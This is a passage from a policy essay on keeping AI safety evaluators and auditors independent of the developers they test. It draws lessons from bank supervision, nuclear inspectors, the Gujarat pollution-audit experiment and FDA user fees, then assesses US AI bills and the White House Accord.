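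That colleague's concern was reasonable, and an AI testing institute would have the same concern about a developer that volunteers its weaknesses. But Fed examiners could demand documents by law, so they needed a friendly relationship much less than AISI does. They protected it anyway, which suggests that legal access alone doesn't prevent deference.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. In its reply to the 2014 reports, the New York Fed "categorically" rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have conflict policies. The recordings come from one party to an employment dispute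 and concern one bank, so they are weak evidence about the whole system. But they closely match what many people had told Beim two years before Segarra arrived.

Dudley told a Senate hearing that November that he saw a supervisor as more like a fire warden than a police officer. A fire warden needs the building owner's cooperation, but he also needs to be able to report a blocked exit without losing his job. The law gave Segarra little protection of that kind. A federal judge dismissed her case because the guidance she had invoked was advisory, so her complaint didn't allege a violation of a law or regulation that the whistleblower statute covered. An AI evaluator whose concerns rest on a voluntary code or a developer's own safety policy could face the same problem.

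Even deferential supervisors can prevent a fair amount of risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, a 2020 study by the New York Fed economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compared banks of similar size that received different amounts of supervision. This was possible because the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, and a bank that ranks among the largest in one district might not in another. The banks with more attention held less risky loans and had steadier earnings, without growing more slowly. The New York Fed had an interest in that result, but the comparison is a good one.

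### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the 1970s and extended the programme to every site after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A site normally has at least two. They walk through the plant, watch the operators, read maintenance records and attend meetings. The company must give them an office and let them go anywhere an ordinary plant employee can, subject to security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way unless the inspector asks them to.

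The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employs and pays the resident inspectors, who may normally spend no more than seven years at one plant. They, their spouses and their young children may not own shares in companies on the NRC's list of restricted nuclear businesses. Specialist teams from regional offices inspect the plants separately. When inspectors find a problem, the NRC rates its importance by colour, from green to red. A worse rating leads to more inspection and can end in a shutdown. A plant manager who has befriended the resident inspector can't easily persuade the whole agency to drop that response.

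The programme's best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football through the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak, such as rust that kept clogging air filters, but hadn't understood them. NRC staff had also drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then let the plant run until February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that concern about the owner's finances had contributed to this decision. Seven-year limits and share bans could not have prevented either mistake.

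Inspection worked much better at Fort Calhoun, in Nebraska. In 2010 NRC inspectors concluded that the plant was not properly prepared for a severe flood. Its owner disputed the finding but improved the flood defences. The Missouri River surrounded the plant the following summer, and the reactor, which was already shut down for refuelling, stayed safe.

Two cases can't establish how well the programme works overall. American plants became much safer after the 1970s, but operators also improved their training and founded an industry body to inspect one another, so nobody can credit the whole improvement to resident inspectors. The economist Jonathan Feinstein analysed more than 1,000 inspections in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) and found that NRC inspectors differed considerably in how many violations they detected. A plant may therefore have a clean record partly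 because its inspector detects few violations.

### Four protections against deference

Who employs an inspector matters most when a finding would delay a product. A Boeing engineer who reported a problem to the FAA could damage her standing with the managers who set her pay. Public employment removes that risk, but the New York Fed's experience shows that it doesn't make examiners willing to confront a bank. Kwak's account of cultural capture helps explain why, as examiners may come to share the outlook of the people they see every day.

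Rotating inspectors deals with part of that problem. It limits how long friendships can build up, and the next inspector may notice something the last one had stopped seeing, a reason that Feinstein's results strengthen. But if deference can set in within three weeks, a seven-year limit is far too long to prevent it, and frequent moves would leave inspectors without the detailed knowledge that justifies stationing them on site. Rotation works best as a supplement to review by people who have no relationship with the company to protect.

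Banking provides unusually good evidence for such a second team. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examined in turn on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state supervisors. Tougher supervisors could not have been picking worse banks, because the schedule decided who examined each bank and when. If only one team had examined these banks, nobody would have known how much the result depended on the team. A second team must also be able to see the first team's raw evidence. In the MAX case, two FAA offices held different facts about the same software, which is much less useful than two offices checking the same facts.

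Inspectors need a protected way to disagree with their managers in case the inspector is right and the managers are wrong. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, used the NRC's formal procedure for this in 2013 to argue that the reactors should close until the owner showed they could withstand earthquakes from newly studied faults. An NRC panel rejected his argument, and the agency later released the documents. Peck still worked for the NRC, and outsiders could compare his reasoning with the panel's. Segarra's disagreement became public only because she had made secret recordings.

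### The SAFE AI Act and two other bills

Of the three cases, the nuclear programme is the most similar to the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that under the act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before it released them. That would close the gap in pre-release testing that AISI's directors described to the British prime minister. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also limit how quickly a company increased its models' capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight.

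The sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. They had published an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents and could face civil penalties, and that states could adopt stronger rules. Maloy said the aim was to bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

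In September, Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called truly independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, but independent verification organisations would do the testing.

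The FRONTIER Act also uses such organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original version in July as H.R. 9925, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A Commerce Department official would have licensed the verifiers under that version, and breaches of its reporting rules would have carried penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

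| Proposal | Who would test models | Can the government block a model? | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes, because release requires approval | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | Proposed by Trahan, not passed |

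The SAFE AI sponsors released their draft text on 2 December, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service, and Schiff's announcement followed a day later. None of the three proposals is law. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the next one. Hashim and colleagues point out that even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once.

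### How far the comparison holds

The evaluators would work for the government, which avoids Boeing's conflict of interest. The law should also give them access like that of nuclear inspectors, who can walk in unannounced. At an AI company, this would mean being able to open logs, query an unreleased model and read what its agents have been doing, without first asking the team responsible. METR's staff at Anthropic already have access like an employee's, but Anthropic can withdraw it. A company should not be able to withdraw a statutory evaluator's access.

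Rotating evaluators among AI companies would be harder than rotating inspectors in the nuclear industry, which has more than 50 sites in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its commentary on OpenAI's plan for federal testing, counts roughly five frontier developers. An evaluator who moved every 18 months would have worked inside all of them in seven and a half years. She would know more about the competitors' secrets than almost anyone in the industry, and any of the five would have good reason to hire her. For a year or so after she leaves government, Congress could bar her from joining a company she had examined. It imposed a similar one-year ban on senior bank examiners in 2004, after an examiner went to work for a bank he had supervised. But a ban covering all five developers would close off most of the best jobs in her field, so the government would have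 to pay her enough to accept it.

The Commerce Department's testing centre doesn't yet have the money to put evaluators inside all five companies and do its other work. A team of six at each company, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would cost $9 million a year if each evaluator cost $300,000 including overheads. That would leave $1 million of the centre's present budget for a second team, compute and everything else. A government that could afford only one group of evaluators might do better to keep some of them outside the companies, because five isolated teams with nobody checking their work would repeat the New York Fed's problem.

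Nuclear inspectors also have clearer and more stable standards to inspect against. A reactor's licence and operating limits change slowly, and a valve either meets its specification or doesn't. AI developers change their models constantly, and experts still disagree about how to measure some of the most serious risks. An AI evaluator would therefore have to rely more on judgement, which makes it easier for a persuasive engineer to talk her out of a concern and harder for her to prove that her managers were wrong to overrule her. Legal protection for dissent would have to cover reasoned concerns about danger, even where no rule had been broken.

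AI safety tests are easier to recheck than inspections of reactors or banks. A developer can preserve the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested, along with every question and answer. A second team that has never met the company's staff could repeat the test a week later, which would have been impossible with Segarra's meeting with Goldman. If the second result was much worse, someone would have to explain the difference.

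## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A second team that repeats a safety test is useful only if it is free to contradict the first. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to please whoever awards it. The government would pay the salaries of the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act, but other American plans depend on private auditors, and six AI companies have agreed to hire their own by 31 December 2026.

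### What a harsh report costs the auditor

Suppose a developer pays an auditor one fee a year and renews the contract each year with probability p. After the current year, the auditor can expect p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) more fees. That is nine fees if p is 90%, but only one if a harsh report lowers p to 50%. The report would cost the auditor eight expected fees, or $8 million if each fee is $1 million, even if the developer never threatened the auditor or asked it to change the report. The auditor would also avoid the expense of doing the lost audits, so at a 20% profit margin its expected profit would fall by $1.6 million.

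The auditor also has to consider the chance of being exposed for a report that was too lenient. If exposure would end its business, an auditor with ten such clients would risk 90 future fees to protect eight, so an honest report is more profitable once the chance of exposure is above about 9%. An auditor with a single client would risk only nine fees to protect eight, which raises the threshold to 89%. Large accounting firms have many clients, but an AI evaluator may have one or two, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. Extra clients also help less if they all want a lenient auditor. If one harsh report cuts the odds of renewal to 50% for all ten clients, the threshold goes back up to 89%.

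If a public body draws auditors by lot and pays them a fixed fee, an auditor's chance of future work no longer depends on what it writes about the developer. The developer could still try to influence the auditor by offering a bribe or a job.

### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea on factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator certified auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors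 who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

Plants, auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old rules. Plants in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant from a central pool. That was nearly twice what the other plants reported paying, and enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely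 an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The researchers also had the colleges test some of the plants under the old rules, to check how accurate the usual audits were. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of those plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Auditors had reported readings just under the limit for 73% of the plants, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

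The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations at plants that hadn't chosen it, so the drop can't have come from the new system attracting firms that were already more honest. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors in the new system put 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, while only 14% of the colleges' readings fell there.

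About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The average effect was also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

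The dirtiest plants risked the most from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Making audits of AI companies more honest would probably have less effect if nobody could act on the findings.

The researchers tested random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat measurements as a single package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have won business despite the repeat measurements. If auditors had been assigned at random but paid less than the cost of an audit, they would still have had a reason to skip the measurements. Payments for accuracy began a year later, and the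 pollution levels auditors reported jumped at that point. This suggests the payments had an effect of their own, but the evidence is weaker because every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at once.

This system would be harder to run for AI. Thirty-four audit firms worked at the plants in the second year, but very few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Choosing at random between only two candidates achieves little if one has just worked for the developer. The colleges could also measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and treat their own reading as the truth. When two teams disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, there is no comparable measurement to settle the matter, and a bonus for agreement would encourage them to copy each other. Paying for accuracy would work much better for a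 hacking test with a clear pass mark.

### Drug reviewers paid by drug companies

The money in Gujarat's pool came from funds raised for the study, so the experiment doesn't show whether an industry can safely fund such a pool itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied partly on industry money since 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to meet deadlines, with a target of ten months for most standard applications. By the mid-2020s, a company paid more than $4 million to submit a new drug with clinical data. Fees from all the industries the FDA regulates supplied nearly half of its budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs.

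A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it, and it can't take the drug to a rival American regulator, so the FDA doesn't lose a customer by rejecting a drug. The industry has more influence when the law authorizing the fees comes up for renewal every five years. The FDA negotiates its targets with the companies beforehand, and if Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would struggle to pay many of its reviewers. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs already on sale, the part of its work that companies had least reason to speed up.

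In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the act took effect to 3.5% in the eight years after.

The deadlines may still have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter, who set the strict standard for proving capture described earlier, studied them with two colleagues. Their paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those drugs had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of a new severe warning. Both estimates were very uncertain because such events are rare. FDA staff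 replied that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline.

Faster access to drugs under the act also saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, according to a 2008 estimate by the economist Tomas Philipson and his colleagues. By their most pessimistic calculation, drugs that later proved unsafe led to the loss of about 56,000 years of life.

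Carpenter's results are evidence against the deadlines more than the fees, since a taxpayer-funded agency could face the same rush. But the drug industry paid the fees in return for the deadlines. OpenAI's proposal for federal testing includes a harsher version of this trade. A drug remains unapproved when an FDA reviewer misses a deadline, whereas the proposal would let a developer release its model if the testing agency missed a deadline for lack of staff.

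### A levy on AI developers

Congress could combine the drug fees with the Gujarat system. It would charge every large developer a levy, put the money into one fund and let a public body assign auditors and pay them from it. A fund of $60 million a year would be six times CAISI's budget, but split among six developers it would cost an average of $10 million each, which is small for companies of this size. Small developers could be exempt so that the levy doesn't become the kind of barrier to entry that Stigler described.

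The small number of payers is a bigger problem than the amount. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American bank regulator, received between 12% and 15% of its income from one firm, Washington Mutual, and supervised it weakly until the bank failed in 2008. If six developers paid equally into the AI fund, each would supply about 17% of it. A legal duty to pay would stop a developer from withholding its share, but the developer could still lobby for a smaller levy after a bad report.

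Congress could make that harder by setting the formula in law for more than five years and letting the fund keep a year's spending in reserve. The fund should also buy compute, because a levy that covered only salaries would leave evaluators such as METR partly dependent on free tokens from developers.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of protection:

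1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

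The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive signed it but said it was only "a start".

At first the Accord had no dates either. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

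Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, much as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment. The board committee supervises the process and receives the auditor's reports. The published commitments don't require a company to show those reports to the government or the public, and they don't give the task force a say in who qualifies as an auditor.

US law makes a committee of independent directors at each public company responsible for appointing and paying the financial auditor, so that managers don't choose the person who checks their accounts. The AI companies could give the committee the same responsibility. But the auditor is due a month before the committee's first promised meeting, so managers may well have chosen the auditor by then.

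The deadline for the auditor also falls a month before the deadline for the standards it will check. A company might reasonably want the auditor's advice on drafting those standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives as an example of a conflict of interest. She points out that the Accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but her criticism is correct.

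Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such undercutting happened in Gujarat, where the market price fell below the cost of an honest audit. An AI evaluator that plans to spend $170,000 on computing for one set of tests can't easily match the price of a firm that only reads the company's documents and interviews its staff.

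Under the Accord, AI companies choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits. But after the Enron scandal, Congress created a separate body to register, inspect and fine the auditors of public companies. No one has that job for the auditors hired under the Accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could take on the role if it had the power to see the auditors' evidence and disqualify those who did poor work.

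Financial auditing remains vulnerable to the problem despite inspection. Credit rating, the other main example of companies paying for opinions about themselves, also shows signs of it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

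The Accord is still an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023. It puts an outside auditor and a board committee in the same process, and it sets dates that journalists can check. A company that receives a bad report will find it harder to claim that it didn't know. But a favourable report from an auditor the company chose could persuade legislators that the problem is under control, which is the effect Yew and Judge warned about.

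### Licensed private auditors

Several proposals would have the government license auditors but leave the auditing to private organisations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would receive a certificate protecting it from tort claims over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

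Ball wants the government to authorise several such bodies and let them compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. He thinks that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which method of oversight works best. He would also have these private bodies oversee each company rather than each model, so that they could examine models a developer uses only internally.

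The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their plan, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. The independent verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills are a similar idea.

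Competition among auditors might produce better tests, and the public would not have to depend on one agency that the industry could capture. But an auditor that depends on developers' fees might compete by being easy to satisfy. Before the financial crisis, American banks could similarly choose their regulator by changing the type of charter they held. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended heavily on fees from Washington Mutual. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the Office.

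Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it. A strong one would be for the government to withdraw a lax body's authorisation and end the legal protection of every developer that body had certified. Developers with good safety records would then have a reason to avoid a body known for leniency. But the government would have to be willing to remove the protection from several of the country's largest AI companies at once, and the companies would know it might be reluctant to do so.

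The legal protection also makes an auditor's mistake more harmful. If an auditor hired under the Accord is too lenient, someone harmed by the model can still sue the developer. Under Ball's plan, a lenient certificate could take away that right when a customer misuses the model, so the public might be worse off than with no certificate.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who can act against a careless examiner |
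|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The state regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The state regulator, with lower pay for inaccurate work in year two |
| US drug reviews | The FDA | Drug companies and taxpayers | The FDA's managers |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Ball's proposal | The developer, from an authorised list | The developer | The government |

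### How a developer could shop for a lenient auditor

In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to launch an agent and suspects its protections against hacking are weak. It asks five auditors how they would test the agent and hires the one that proposes the fewest tests. The contract covers the finished product but not the version without safeguards. When the draft report is still critical, the developer disputes the findings and ends the contract before the auditor signs a final version. It then hires another firm, which finds little wrong in a narrower test, and publishes that firm's report.

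None of these steps requires anyone to lie. The developer can attribute each one to cost, secrecy or a genuine disagreement about method, and the last explanation will often be plausible. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Certifying auditors would not be enough to catch the developer, since all five could hold valid licences.

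A public register would make it harder for a developer to abandon an audit quietly. The developer would have to record each audit and its scope when it began, so there would be a record even if the audit was never finished. The United States already has a similar rule for financial auditors. A public company that changes its auditor must tell investors within four business days and disclose any recent serious disagreements, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI auditor would need the same right to speak, and its contract could not let the developer remove it. It would also help to set a minimum scope that lists the risks every audit must cover and requires a clear statement of anything left out.

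A register would let outsiders see a developer shopping for a lenient auditor, but only random assignment would take away the developer's choice of auditor. The six companies that signed the Accord could try random assignment without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund run by an organisation that none of them controls, and that organisation could pick each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified ones. A company could still leave the fund after a bad report, as it can leave the Accord, but its departure would be public.

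## Public oversight of the testers

Choosing auditors by random draw can stop a developer from picking its own, but the public still can't tell whether the auditor did the job well. The public has the same problem with government testers, because they work under confidentiality, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its research altogether. Outsiders need a way to find out whether the testers are competent and whether a company or a minister has put pressure on them.

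Wei and colleagues end their study of AI policy with preliminary remedies for companies' influence. They first suggest money and skilled staff for government, universities and civil society, so that officials rely less on the industry for information. They also suggest watchdogs, independent review of rules, public advocates, disclosure of lobbying, stricter ethics rules and earlier access to policymaking for groups outside the industry. Most interviewees doubted that transparency rules would be enough to curb companies' influence. Other fields have tried several of these ideas, with mixed results.

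### Agreements, meetings and records

A testing body could publish a short record of every test, listing the dates of access, the version of the model, what the testers asked for and what the developer refused. This would reveal few trade secrets and give little help to an attacker. Britain's published memoranda with developers contain none of this information.

Meeting records are more common. The European Commission has published its most senior officials' meetings with lobbyists since 2014 and extended the rule to other managers in 2025. Outsiders can use these records to count who gets meetings. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited a figure that 77% of top Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. But another thought disclosing meetings would be only slightly effective, since a register doesn't show what anyone said. Testers also talk to developers'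 engineers all the time, and a log of every call would be useless. Recording any request to change, delay or drop a finding would be better.

Freedom of information laws give the public only weak oversight of the testers. In 1992 a US appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that an industry body had given it voluntarily, because the body didn't normally make them public. In 2019 the Supreme Court took a similarly broad view of confidential business information in general. Much of what developers give CAISI would probably get the same protection unless Congress wrote a different rule for AI tests.

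### A duty to publish

Since 2007, American law has required the FDA to publish its main review documents for many newly approved drugs, within 30 days of approval if the active ingredient is new. The documents must summarize any disagreements among the reviewers or with the company, and how the FDA resolved them. The agency removes trade secrets before publishing them.

Outsiders have made good use of FDA reviews, some of which were public before that law. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues compared the agency's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have positive results, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive. They could not have made this comparison if the agency had kept its reviews secret.

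An AI testing body could have a similar duty to publish a summary within 30 days of a model's release, including any serious weakness the developer had not fixed. It would have to delay publishing some details. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In 2021 makers took an average of 52 days, down from about 80 three years earlier, though the deadline may not have caused the improvement. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous should stay secret permanently, but the testers could still report that they had found one.

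Officials could abuse these exceptions to hide an embarrassing result. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an AI safety law, has a rule for developers that would also suit testers. A developer that redacts a required document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An auditor could then check whether the reason was genuine.

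### Jobs and shares

The evidence on the revolving door is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined law firms defending the agency's targets had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps to show off their skill. AI evaluators are probably more like the patent examiners, since the company they examine is often their likely employer.

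Evaluators would more easily accept a one-year ban on joining a developer they had tested, like the one for senior bank examiners, if the government paid them during it. If two evaluators left each year and each cost $300,000, the total would be $600,000, or 6% of CAISSI's budget. That is expensive for a small centre, but an unpaid ban would put off more applicants.

Financial conflicts need separate rules. US law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own investments. Someone who joins from a developer may own shares that are hard to sell because the company is still private. The government can let officials postpone the tax on the sale if they have to sell, but they should stay out of tests of that company until they have sold their shares. An academic told Wei and colleagues that conflict reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries because ethics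 offices didn't know the field. Wei and colleagues suggest more funding and specialised training for those offices.

Disclosing later job changes can also help readers judge a report's advice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, notes that one of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives the law's incident reports. Dean Ball, who proposed the system of competing private regulators, advised on the report and is now at OpenAI. None of these moves shows that anyone slanted the advice.

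### Auditors and committees that can read secrets

A public auditor can read material that it can't publish. Since 1978 Congress's Government Accountability Office has had legal access to bank regulators' confidential files, with limits on what it may reveal about individual banks. In 2019 it published *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture*, a report on the regulator of national banks.

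The GAO could do the same for AI testing. Each year it could pick a few tests at random, compare the draft reports with the final ones and ask why any finding had become milder. It would need technical help to judge whether the tests were good, but it could notice without that help if a serious warning had disappeared after a phone call.

Legislators can also hear evidence in private, as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee does when it oversees the intelligence agencies. But the prime minister has to clear the committee's reports before publication. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it wasn't published until July 2020, after a general election. A committee that oversees AI testers should have a fixed deadline for clearance, after which it could publish everything except passages the government had marked as secret.

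### A seat for public-interest groups

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy, called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They thought regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating than by fighting, but that cooperation also makes capture easier. They therefore wanted to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

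Companies could try to capture that group too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making its position contestable, so that a rival group could replace it if it became too friendly with the companies. For AI testing, a government could hold an open competition for the seat every two or three years and exclude groups that take developers' money.

British factories have had a partial version of this since the 1970s. Unions can appoint safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and receive information from government inspectors. A 1995 study by Barry Reilly and two colleagues found that workplaces where unions chose all the worker members of a safety committee had roughly half the injury rate of those where managers handled safety alone. The factories may have differed in other ways, but the result is encouraging. Union representatives know the machines they inspect, but a consumer group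 would need to hire people who understand frontier models.

California has a way to pay for that kind of expertise. Groups that make a "substantial contribution" to a decision by the state's utility regulator can recover their reasonable costs from the utility companies, which pass them on to customers. But the regulator decides whether a contribution was substantial, so groups that criticise it also depend on it for money. A similar scheme for AI could have an independent panel make that decision.

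Timing matters as well as money. An interviewee at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry has the most influence before officials write a draft, because that is when officials frame the problem. A public-interest group that first sees a testing agreement when it is ready to sign has missed that stage.

### Who brings evidence to AI rule-makers?

American agencies generally have to invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them. This lets outsiders take part, but it also lets companies overwhelm officials with technical material, a problem Wagner called information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of information capture in 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, all of which had led to a government response such as guidance or a report.

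The researchers collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates and anything shorter than two pages. An AI model extracted the sources each comment cited, and they checked it against 101 documents they had marked by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for the length of each comment and for repeated comments from the same organisation.

| Commenter | All citations, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
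|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other type of organisation, and most of those sources were websites. They were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 commenters, including civil society groups and universities as well as companies, made 55% of the self-citations. About 42% of citations to research were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, with no clear difference between types of commenter.

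Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That is fair, but they counted citations, and a company's real advantage may be facts that only it knows and has no reason to cite. They also could not measure whether the evidence changed any official's mind, and companies can lobby in private. The study does show that universities and civil society groups provide a great deal of evidence when officials openly ask for it, which is a good argument for inviting comments on how a testing body plans to run its tests.

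### Incident reports under SB 53

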